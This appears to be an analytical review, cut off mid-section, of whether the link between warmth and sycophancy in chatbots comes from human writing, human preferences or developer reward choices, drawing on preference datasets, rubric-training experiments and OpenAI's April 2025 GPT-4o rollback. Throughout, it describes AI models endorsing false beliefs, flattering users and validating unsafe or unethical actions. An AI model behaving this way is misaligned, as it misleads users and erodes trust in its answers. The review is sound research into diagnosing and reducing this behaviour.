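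Most of the models yielded before any assistant training, but when they started depended on the data. Late in OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, the measure of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced data that included instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the first available version. Apertus 8B scored only 0.10 at the end of pretraining and 0.27 after fine-tuning on examples. The median change from base model to finished assistant was 0.11, though some scores rose and others fell.

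OLMo-3 illustrates a general problem with using base models as evidence about human writing. Developers now add instruction-style material before pretraining ends, so a base model that yields to users may have learned to do so from examples of how an assistant should behave. Apertus also had some instruction-style sources in its pretraining data but yielded little, so the presence of such material doesn't by itself determine whether a model yields.

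The base models that Yao and colleagues tested mostly withstood bare challenges such as "Are you sure?", but many of those that Huang and Cai tested gave way. A difference in design could explain this. Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the model had chosen, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts that they had written for the model, which has less reason to defend a verdict it would not have given.

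Pretrained base models also poorly predicted which stories would make a finished model yield. Huang and Cai measured how strongly each model yielded on each of 240 stories, then tested how well earlier versions predicted this pattern after accounting for answers that changed without any pressure. For six finished models that shared a base with others, the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error in predicting how strongly they yielded to an opposing opinion. Each model's own version after preference training removed between 85% and 98%. Models that shared a base but had different later training yielded on different stories.

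The exception was five versions of OLMo-3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on example replies. For these, the base model predicted between 33% and 94% of the final pattern. So fine-tuning may overwrite much of what a model learned in pretraining about when to give way. This is evidence against the view that human writing fixes the details of sycophancy, though such writing could still supply a general tendency.

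Yang and colleagues examined the training text of the three open models whose sycophancy they had measured at each stage. They found a direction in each model's activations by comparing answers that agreed with a user's opinion to answers that did not. They then calculated how far each training text lay along that direction, with zero as the average training text.

| Model | Pretraining text | Fine-tuning examples | Preference data |
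|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.034 | +0.014 | +0.001 |

Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families, though the Tülu 3 result is for substitute text because the original is not public. The four highest-scoring datasets always came from fine-tuning. High-scoring datasets tended to be subjective, describe named people and use words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while drier, more factual datasets scored lowest.

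That is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that warm wording and agreement occur together in training text, but most of that text is the wrong kind to support the human-writing view. Other chatbots generated a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, so the association may come from those chatbots' training. The evidence is also indirect, because cheerful prose could move a model's activations in the same direction as agreement without containing any. Pretraining text may also score low partly because it isn't formatted as conversation.

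In the same three model families, the base models already tended to accept the assumptions in a user's question, but emotional validation of the user rose sharply with fine-tuning on examples. Validation is the part of sycophancy closest to warmth, so its rise during fine-tuning is some evidence against human writing as the source of the link.

These studies are only limited evidence because they measure how sycophantic a base model is overall, not whether it agrees more when it writes warmly. A base model that answers like a brusque forum poster could score low on every sycophancy test and still have learned that affectionate people rarely contradict each other. Another might accept every claim in its prompt whatever its tone, so a high score would not establish the link either.

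To test directly whether the link comes from human writing, researchers would give a base model a conversation in which someone states a falsehood, begin the reply with either a few affectionate words or a few neutral ones, and count how often the model goes on to correct the mistake. They would need an older base model, or one whose public training corpus contains no assistant-style data. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment.

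### Do warm people correct each other less?

The claim about human writing can also be tested without a model. The quantity to measure is

D = P(correction | neutral or cold wording) − P(correction | warm wording)

where both probabilities are for replies to someone who has just said something false. If people who write warmly correct 50% of mistakes and others correct 60%, D is 10 percentage points. About 400 replies of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of that size reliably, so the study need not be expensive.

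The main difficulty is judging warmth fairly. A correction can make a reply seem colder, so D may come out positive just because raters saw the whole reply. The raters judging warmth would have to see the reply with the correcting sentence hidden, while other raters decide whether the full reply corrects the mistake. The sample should include letters, transcripts and private messages as well as forum posts. People often reply to a stranger online because the stranger is wrong, and those who notice a mistake and say nothing leave no text.

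Whether to adjust for this depends on the question. To find out whether warmth makes people less frank, researchers should compare warm and cold replies to the same mistake in the same setting. But a language model learns from whatever people wrote down, including the effects of who chose to reply, so the raw figure in a typical pretraining corpus is the relevant one for finding out what a model could have learned.

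None of the studies discussed here reports such a figure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on politeness and white lies, which makes a positive D plausible but does not show how large it is in written text. The social sycophancy test that Yang and colleagues used includes human replies scored the same way as the models' replies, but the scores are not separated by warmth. Separating them would be an easy first step, although the test covers personal advice and cannot show how people respond to factual mistakes.

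## The case that the link comes from what people prefer

Chatbots could learn the link from the people who judge their replies, even if people who write warmly correct each other as often as anyone else does. A preference that most people share would affect every company's chatbots, whatever text they were first trained on.

The simplest version of the argument is that people like both friendliness and agreement, so training on their choices makes a chatbot friendlier and more sycophantic. This would explain why many chatbots are both, but not the Oxford result, in which training for warmth alone also increased agreement. A model that learned both habits from the same rewards might link them as traits of one character, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. Alternatively, people may perceive agreement itself as warmth, in which case training a model to seem warm also trains it to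 agree.

### What predicts people's choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) made an early attempt to measure what people reward. They sampled 15,000 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in each pair, and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features. Some features concerned manner, such as which reply was friendlier, more polite or more empathetic. Others concerned content, such as which was more truthful and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated or implied.

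They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a reply:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of a feature, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in a separate set of pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

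Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although sounding authoritative mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that agreed more with the user and was otherwise equal would be preferred at most about 56% of the time.

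The regression also included friendliness, empathy and politeness, so the estimate for agreement applies to replies that match on all three. The crowdworkers therefore liked agreement itself, not just the pleasant tone that may come with it.

The analysis also suggests that friendliness and agreement were not closely tied in HH-RLHF. When two features nearly always occur together, a regression can't separate their effects, and its estimates for the two become strongly negatively correlated. Sharma and colleagues found a negative correlation stronger than 0.3 between the estimates for only one pair of features, agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied beliefs. A model trained on HH-RLHF would therefore probably have had many examples of friendliness without agreement, and of agreement without friendliness.

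Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreement, friendliness and truthfulness each have a weight of 0.24, so a reply with an advantage in only one of them wins 56% of the time. For the user who wants to take antibiotics for a cold, a warm correction and a warm endorsement would each win half the time against the other, because truthfulness and agreement cancel out. But the warm correction would beat a cold endorsement 56% of the time. People with these preferences reward warmth and don't penalize sycophancy, but they give no extra reward for combining the two.

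Preferences could create that connection more directly if people forgave falsehoods more readily in warm replies. The regression cannot detect this because it only adds up the effects of the features.

### When the agreeing reply is false

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it may not be a preference for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues therefore collected 266 misconceptions, such as that people use only ten percent of their brains, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a short correction written by a person, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. They produced the agreeing reply by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

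The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. This suggests that much of the short correction's disadvantage came from its lack of explanation, not from correcting the misconception. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how ordinary agreeing replies would score.

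Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment mainly tests whether a good argument for a falsehood can fool people who can't check it. It is much weaker evidence about whether people enjoy being agreed with.

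Optimising a chatbot against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies were less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated such mistakes and tailored its feedback to what the user liked, though some sycophancy was present before that stage. Placing a request for truthful answers before the conversation made the same reward model favour less sycophantic replies. Human approval went into all of these results, but the amount of sycophancy depended on how the researchers used it.

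### Three sets of preference data

Sharma and colleagues' regression does not separate agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, does so in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were told to judge replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, people in five countries chose among four replies.

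The researchers used a language model to label the claims in each user's message as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on, and to rate each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the method matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time. The analysis covered 41,783 graded instances. Splitting the four-way choices in Community Alignment into pairs gives the following results:

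| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both replies were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap between more and less (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

The gap depends partly on how often the two replies differ in agreeableness. When one reply was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' largest effect implies for the same dataset, even though the Meta figure is not adjusted for tone or quality.

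Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The breakdown by type of claim supports this only in part. Each figure below is the gap in points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
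| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

HH-RLHF fits their description fairly well, because the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena does not fit it, because the preference there was stronger when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user was right about a fact. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to invalid moral claims.

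The study also separately counts inappropriate agreement, meaning replies that go along with a claim that calls for correction. For these replies, the gap is only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In more than 80% of pairs, either both replies had this fault or neither did. Where exactly one had it, people chose the faulty reply about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, people therefore favoured inappropriate agreement almost as consistently as agreement in general, and the gap is small mostly because so few pairs offered that choice.

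These results are evidence against the claim that people everywhere reward agreement, since that preference should then appear in Community Alignment too. Language does not explain the exception, because the gap in the English part of that dataset is only 0.7 points. Nationality does not explain it in any simple way either. American participants preferred agreement by 10.1 points when people made invalid factual claims, but preferred less agreement by 14.2 points when people made contested claims about themselves. The second figure rests on only 267 comparisons.

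Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions put people in different roles. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena may pick the reply they personally like, whereas someone in a study of values may think harder about what a good reply would be. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in topic. Community Alignment contains more conversations about morals and self-image and fewer about facts. No experiment has given people the same conversations with different instructions.

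Some evidence still supports the preference view. People penalize chatbots for wrongly contradicting them. In pairs where exactly one reply challenged a valid claim, voters in Chatbot Arena chose the other reply about 74% of the time, and the figures were about 59% in HH-RLHF and 61% in Community Alignment. A model trained on these choices could learn that contradicting users is risky in general, because it can't always tell which users are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

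The preference for agreement also depends on the user's attitude. It rose to 19.3 points in HH-RLHF, 21.8 in Chatbot Arena and 8.6 in Community Alignment when users made a valid claim and signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, Chatbot Arena voters preferred less agreement, by 3.5 points. A model could learn from this to correct people who welcome it and agree with those who don't, even though the second group probably includes many of the people who most need correcting.

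The true preferences may also be somewhat stronger than the measured ones, because random grading errors tend to pull a measured preference towards zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders and again found positive gaps in all three datasets. But any two graders agreed on which of two replies was more validating in only 54–61% of cases, counting ties as a possible answer.

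Training can amplify a weak preference into a large effect, as the mathematical account of RLHF mentioned earlier explains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any model on these data, so they did not test whether that happens here. The direct effect of preference training may often be modest, since Yang and colleagues found that nearly all of their models' final sycophancy was already present before it. Preferences could still have influenced those models indirectly, because some of the chatbots that wrote their fine-tuning examples had probably been through preference training themselves.

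The larger gap in this evidence is that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how far replies agreed with users but not how friendly they sounded. Their data can therefore show that people sometimes reward agreement, but not whether they reward it more in warm replies or whether warmer replies agreed more. Rating the same pairs for warmth would test both.

### Whether agreement comes across as warmth

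If people perceive disagreement as cold, a developer who asks raters for the warmer reply will collect data that favour agreement without meaning to. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested something close to this. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a reply from an AI assistant. The replies came in five levels:

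| Level | Attitude to the user's view | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises it | Corrective, challenging |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | Objective, impersonal |
| Affirmative | Validates it to a limited extent | Polite, mildly warm |
| Sycophantic | Sides with it | Strongly approving, praising |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses and glorifies it | Effusive, flattering |

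Participants rated how warm, friendly and sincere the assistant seemed, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a warmth score. Critical replies scored lowest. Warmth generally rose up to the affirmative level and fell at the two flattering levels, but in conflicts about personal relationships it rose again for the most flattering replies. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and declined with flattery, though the decline seemed smaller in some conflicts about relationships.

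The fall in warmth scores at the highest levels of agreement suggests that more agreement doesn't always seem warmer. This may be partly because the warmth score includes sincerity, and gushing praise can sound friendly but insincere. Training a model to maximise this score would usually produce polite, moderate support rather than flattery.

But moderate support can be sycophantic too. Yu and Rau define sycophancy as excessive validation, so limited, polite validation of the user's side counts as acceptable. By this report's definition, whether such a reply is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right. If the user has treated a friend badly, a reply that validates their side is sycophantic, and it is also the reply most people would find warmest.

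The experiment can't establish that criticism itself seems cold, because its levels change tone and content together. The critical replies are also more challenging in tone, and the supportive ones are politer. No level combines criticism with affectionate wording, as the warm correction in the antibiotics example does. People might have found such a reply just as warm as the affirmative one.

Rehani and colleagues provide evidence that is slightly better at separating manner from content, because their scale divides sycophancy into three parts. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint, not disagreeing and not questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness covers flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation. In two samples of just under 300 people each, participants read a conversation between a chatbot and another person and rated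 the chatbot. The correlations below are for the first and second sample:

| Part of the scale | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |

People who thought a chatbot agreed uncritically also tended to find it empathetic. The correlation was moderate (0.34), meaning that perceived agreement accounts for about 12% of the variation in perceived empathy. People who thought the chatbot was flattering did not tend to find it empathetic, which fits Yu and Rau's finding that warmth usually declines when support becomes effusive.

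Some of that correlation may come from tone. The researchers told one chatbot to agree and flatter and the other to challenge the user, and raters found the first more excited as well as more agreeable. Calculated from the published correlations, the relation between agreement and perceived empathy falls from 0.34 to about 0.26 in the first sample and 0.21 in the second when excitement is held constant. Most of it remains, although excitement is only one aspect of a friendly manner. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people who already find a chatbot kind may be more likely to describe it as supportive.

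Together, the two studies moderately support the idea that people hear some agreement as warmth. The effect should be strongest when people have little to judge warmth by except whether the chatbot took their side, as in a quarrel with a partner. It should be weaker for factual questions, because a chatbot can kindly correct a date or a dose without implying criticism of the person who asked.

### Being agreed with and watching it happen

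Most of these raters were judging replies to somebody else. Rehani and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less likely to notice flattery when they are the ones receiving it, because those who think they are right will take agreement as appropriate. They cite research in which flattery made a good impression even when it was clearly insincere, and a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

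Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice from chatbots in a 2026 paper in *Science*. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the chatbots validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical, and users could prefer and trust the sycophantic advice. Yu and Rau add that such advice left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

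This trust is hard to reconcile with the other ratings unless the form of the sycophancy matters. Onlookers trusted flattering chatbots less, but uncritical agreement made almost no difference to their trust. Advice that quietly takes the user's side could therefore avoid the loss of trust that flattery causes, and the person receiving it has an additional reason to believe it.

When a study finds that people trust sycophantic advice, it matters whether the advice was also friendlier, because people might be responding to the agreement, the kinder tone or both. If agreement earns trust even in neutral wording, people's preferences can make models sycophantic without making them warm, and warmth would be a separate trait that the same people happen to like. Preferences would then explain the link only if a warm tone helped agreement more than it helped correction.

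The difference between recipients and onlookers may also help explain the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims. Its voters are real users comparing replies, so many were probably judging whether a chatbot should have told them they were in the wrong. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the request, and their preference for agreement on such claims was about one-seventh as large. If this explanation is right, a developer who trains on users' own votes will reward agreement on personal matters more than one who pays people to judge other people's conversations, although both train on human preferences.

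## The case that the link comes from particular data and reward choices

A developer decides whose votes to collect, how to word the instructions for a training set and how much weight to give each score. If these decisions create the link, two developers could start from the same pretraining text and end up with very different chatbots, one of which might be both warm and willing to correct people. This could be true even if human writing and taste favour the link a little, as long as the developer's choices matter more.

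### What the Oxford team asked for

The Oxford team meant to change only the style of its training replies, but its instructions to GPT-4o in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* cover more than style. GPT-4o had to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Some instructions call for informality, such as contractions and the word "we". Others call for "acknowledging and validating their feelings", "providing sincere reassurance and encouragement" and "offering gentle comfort".

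It is hard to reassure someone without implying that things are all right, or to encourage them without implying that they are doing well. Even without factual errors, the rewritten replies may have taught the models to approve of the user first and then give an answer that fits. When the researchers asked the warm Llama-70B whether vegetarian foods in shops commonly contain hidden meat, it praised the question as one that "really matters" and claimed that many such foods can "sneak in" meat ingredients.

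The choice of conversations may have made this worse. None of the categories that the team sampled from was for replies that correct a user's mistake, so such replies got into the training set only by chance. (Shi and colleagues blame another feature of the data, its mismatch with the test questions.)

A system prompt made two of the original models more likely to adopt users' mistakes, but it repeated the warmth instructions and omitted the instruction to preserve facts. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the link existed before any warmth training.

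The cold rewriting can't settle the matter, because it removed "validations of feelings" along with the friendly wording. To separate the two, the team would need a training set that is friendly but doesn't validate. The instructions might read as follows:

> Write informally, as a friend would. Use contractions and "we", and show interest in the person's situation. Do not tell them that their feelings, beliefs or plans are justified unless the original reply does. Offer reassurance only where the facts are reassuring. If the original reply corrects them, make the correction just as clear.

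Another training set could do the reverse and add validation in neutral wording, such as "Your reaction is reasonable." If the sycophancy-specific gap were near zero for the friendly set and positive for the validating set, the Oxford result would reflect validation rather than warmth itself.

The weakness of this explanation is that the models would have had to generalise from feelings to facts. Telling a sad person that their sadness makes sense is very different from accepting their mistake about a capital city. If the models did generalise this way, we would expect them to do worst with users who express feelings. The results fit this only in part, because the loss of accuracy grew when users were sad, but not significantly when they were angry or happy.

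### Scoring rules that favour agreement

Developers can also have a judge model score replies against a rubric, a written description of a good reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether training a model with rubrics for kind-sounding values makes it agree too much.

The researchers started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values found in 308,210 conversations between people and an AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely a judge that overvalued each one would be to make a model sycophantic. The researchers kept 200 that had high ratings and came up often. For each of these, they showed Claude 20 pairs of replies, each pair containing one sycophantic and one appropriate reply, and asked which a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. From the 50 values with the strongest lean towards sycophantic replies, they chose a final 20, including supportiveness, empathy, courtesy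 and social harmony.

Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one stressing it and one stressing its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but several rubrics nearly defined the value as agreement. One, for example, described a courteous reply as one that "never contradicts or embarrasses the user".

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, for 1,000 steps against each rubric. At each step the model wrote eight replies to a prompt, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 5. The training then strengthened or weakened each reply according to its advantage:

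advantage = (score − average of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If seven replies score 4 and one scores 5, the best reply has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. The advantages are the same if seven replies score 1 and one scores 5. So a judge that scores agreement only slightly higher, but does so consistently, can push a model toward agreement as strongly as a judge that scores it much higher.

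The test was 3,328 messages in which a user made a false, disputed or unverifiable claim. Models trained on the stressed rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, and models trained on the opposite rubrics 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%. The gap was positive for all 20 values, and these five had the largest:

| Value | What earned a high score under the stressed rubric | Gap (points) |
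|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views and not expressing doubt | 5.98 |
| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's account and framing | 4.66 |
| Social harmony | Avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors | 3.97 |
| Responsiveness | Doing what the user asked without caveats or corrections | 3.73 |
| User compliance | Agreeing with the user and never pushing back | 3.73 |

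Narrative integrity, responsiveness and user compliance have little to do with friendliness, so a developer can train a model to agree without asking for warmth. Empathy, the value closest to the Oxford team's idea of warmth, is not in the table. The empathy rubric rewarded validating feelings but not agreeing with beliefs. This is some evidence that training a model to validate feelings is not enough to make it accept false claims.

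The rubrics had a small effect. Even after training on rubrics that rewarded blunt correction, the model agreed inappropriately 37% of the time, so most of its sycophancy came from earlier stages. However, the gap was still growing when training stopped, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately looked for values that would make a judge favour sycophantic replies and excluded the rest. Their experiment therefore shows that a rubric for a kind-sounding value can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens. The high scores in the selection process don't show this either, because the question to Claude described how each value might lead to sycophancy and pointed out that one reply in each pair was more sycophantic. This probably encouraged Claude to find a connection.

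The researchers also repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values. Stressing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations reduced it. The direction of the change seems to depend on whether the rubric rewards or penalises agreement. But few of the random values concern friendliness, so we can't infer from this experiment how often a rubric for warmth would reward agreement. The researchers also did not measure whether any of the models became warmer.

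### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced its withdrawal, the company had wanted to improve the model's default personality but relied too much on short-term feedback, and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

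The second post explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The balance between these signals affects how the trained model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

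OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy, which none of its pre-release evaluations measured. The results of its automated evaluations were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company launched the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

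By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measures look good.

This is good evidence that reward choices matter. OpenAI describes these updates as new rounds of training on a pretrained model, so the human writing used in pretraining is unlikely to explain why one version was so much more sycophantic than the previous one. However, the company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also did not measure warmth, although testers' comments on tone suggest that the model's manner changed along with the content of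 its answers.

The case also partly supports the preference view, because the new signal came from users' approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that feedback is most biased towards agreement when the person who wrote a message also judges the reply, since that person may believe the mistake in their own message. The paper doesn't test this, but every thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from such a person.

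### When training amplifies agreement

The mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* can be used to estimate how much a change of reward matters. In an idealised version of training, the probability of each possible reply changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the reward for the reply, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that the rate of any behaviour changes by

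Cov(behaviour, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the replies that the model gave before this training. The covariance is positive if replies that show the behaviour tend to have a larger weight, e^(βr), than the others.

The paper applies this to sycophancy, but the result holds for any reward, including one for warmth alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model replies to a user's false belief in these proportions:

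| | Corrective | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20% | 20% |
| Cold | 45% | 15% |

The model is sycophantic in half of its warm replies, a quarter of its cold ones and 35% overall. Suppose a developer rewards warmth, which multiplies the weight of each warm reply by 4. Since 40% of replies are warm, the average weight, Z, is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Sycophantic replies contribute 0.95 of this, so the covariance between weight and sycophancy is 0.95 − 0.35 × 2.2 = 0.18. Sycophancy therefore rises by 0.18 / 2.2, or 8 points, to 43%, even though the reward did not depend on agreement. If sycophancy had been equally common in warm and cold replies, the covariance would have been zero and sycophancy would have stayed at 35%.

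The developer can also add other rewards, whose weights multiply together:

| Reward | Warm replies | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 40% | 35% |
| Warmth × 4 | 73% | 43% |
| Warmth × 4, correction × 2 | 70% | 28% |
| Warmth × 4, correction × 1.2, agreement × 1.5 | 74% | 49% |

The model in the third row is much warmer than the original and less sycophantic, although it started from the same pretraining text. The last row resembles OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which a weaker main signal and a new signal from users pushed the model towards agreement. Replies in both rows are about equally warm, so a friendliness test would not have detected the problem.

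The reward in the third row offsets the link but does not remove it. A third of the warm replies are still sycophantic, compared with 14% of the cold ones, so a user who asks that model to be friendlier might still get more agreement.

The strength of training also matters. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies are sycophantic and that every corrective reply has a reward of 1. Nine in ten sycophantic replies have a reward of 0, but the tenth is charming enough to have a reward of 3. Corrective replies have a higher average reward, and gentle training (β = 0.5) reduces sycophancy to 26%. Stronger training increasingly favors the few charming replies, so sycophancy is 31% with β = 1 and 71% with β = 2. This might partly explain why Sharma and colleagues got different results when they used the same reward model in different ways.

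The rewards also depend on which comparisons a developer collects. Reward models usually learn from the log-odds of people's choices. Suppose people choose the sycophantic reply 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where it is obviously harmful. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = −0.04, so sycophantic replies get slightly lower rewards than corrections on average, even though people preferred sycophancy in most pairs. If the developer left out the pairs with obviously harmful replies, sycophantic replies would get higher rewards on average.

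To test how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A developer's mix of prompts could therefore determine whether sycophancy rises or falls overall.

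The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would keep sycophancy from rising. In the example that rewards only warmth, the change would divide the weight of each sycophantic reply by about 1.4, which returns sycophancy to 35% and leaves 71% of replies warm. The researchers haven't tested the change in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when a reply agrees with a false belief.

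### Whether developers would choose differently

Developers working independently may still tend to make the same choices. The Oxford researchers wanted to change the model's style, but their instructions asked for validation. Claude Opus, without any instruction about sycophancy, wrote that a courteous reply never contradicts the user. When OpenAI asked its users what they liked, they favoured agreement often enough to cause trouble. If almost everyone who describes kindness includes agreement, the link comes from a common human idea of kindness, and the instructions and rubrics only transfer that idea to the model.

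The mathematics is compatible with this reply, because optimisation amplifies a bias towards agreement but doesn't create one. The bias has to come from the reward or from the model's earlier behaviour. When the reward is based on people's choices, the obvious source is those people's preference for agreement.

But the evidence for a common pull is limited. Claude Opus wrote those rubrics for values that the researchers had chosen because the values seemed likely to encourage agreement. The model also went through the kind of training in dispute, so it may have learned there to equate courtesy with agreement. And some of its rubrics for the random values reward warmth without rewarding agreement. The one for physical comfort rewards "warm and considerate framing" and reassuring context for upsetting information, but not accepting what the user believes.

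A link that is only a common default is also easier to change than a necessary one. In the example with invented numbers, a modest reward for correction was enough to offset the effect of rewarding warmth, and OpenAI's main reward signal apparently did something similar before the April update. The human tendency to pair warmth with agreement may be real and still have little effect on a model whose developer tests for it.

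To find out how common the default is, researchers could give several dozen developers the same definition of warmth, ask each to write a rubric independently, and train a copy of the same model on each rubric. If most of the rubrics reward agreement or penalise correction, the link is a normal result of trying to make a model warm. If sycophancy also rises under the rubrics that mention only tone, their wording can't be the cause, and the model must already have associated friendliness with agreement.

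## What control models show

Researchers have trained several control models to test how much of the Oxford result comes from warmth, and the results seem to conflict. Training on cold replies did almost no harm in the Oxford experiment, but Shi and colleagues found that training on ordinary replies could do as much harm as training on warm ones.

### What a control has to hold fixed

Three effects could change the error rate of a model trained on rewritten ShareGPT conversations:

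- F, the effect of training on these conversations at all, including any distribution shift
- R, the effect of having a second model rewrite the replies, which might shorten, tidy or correct them
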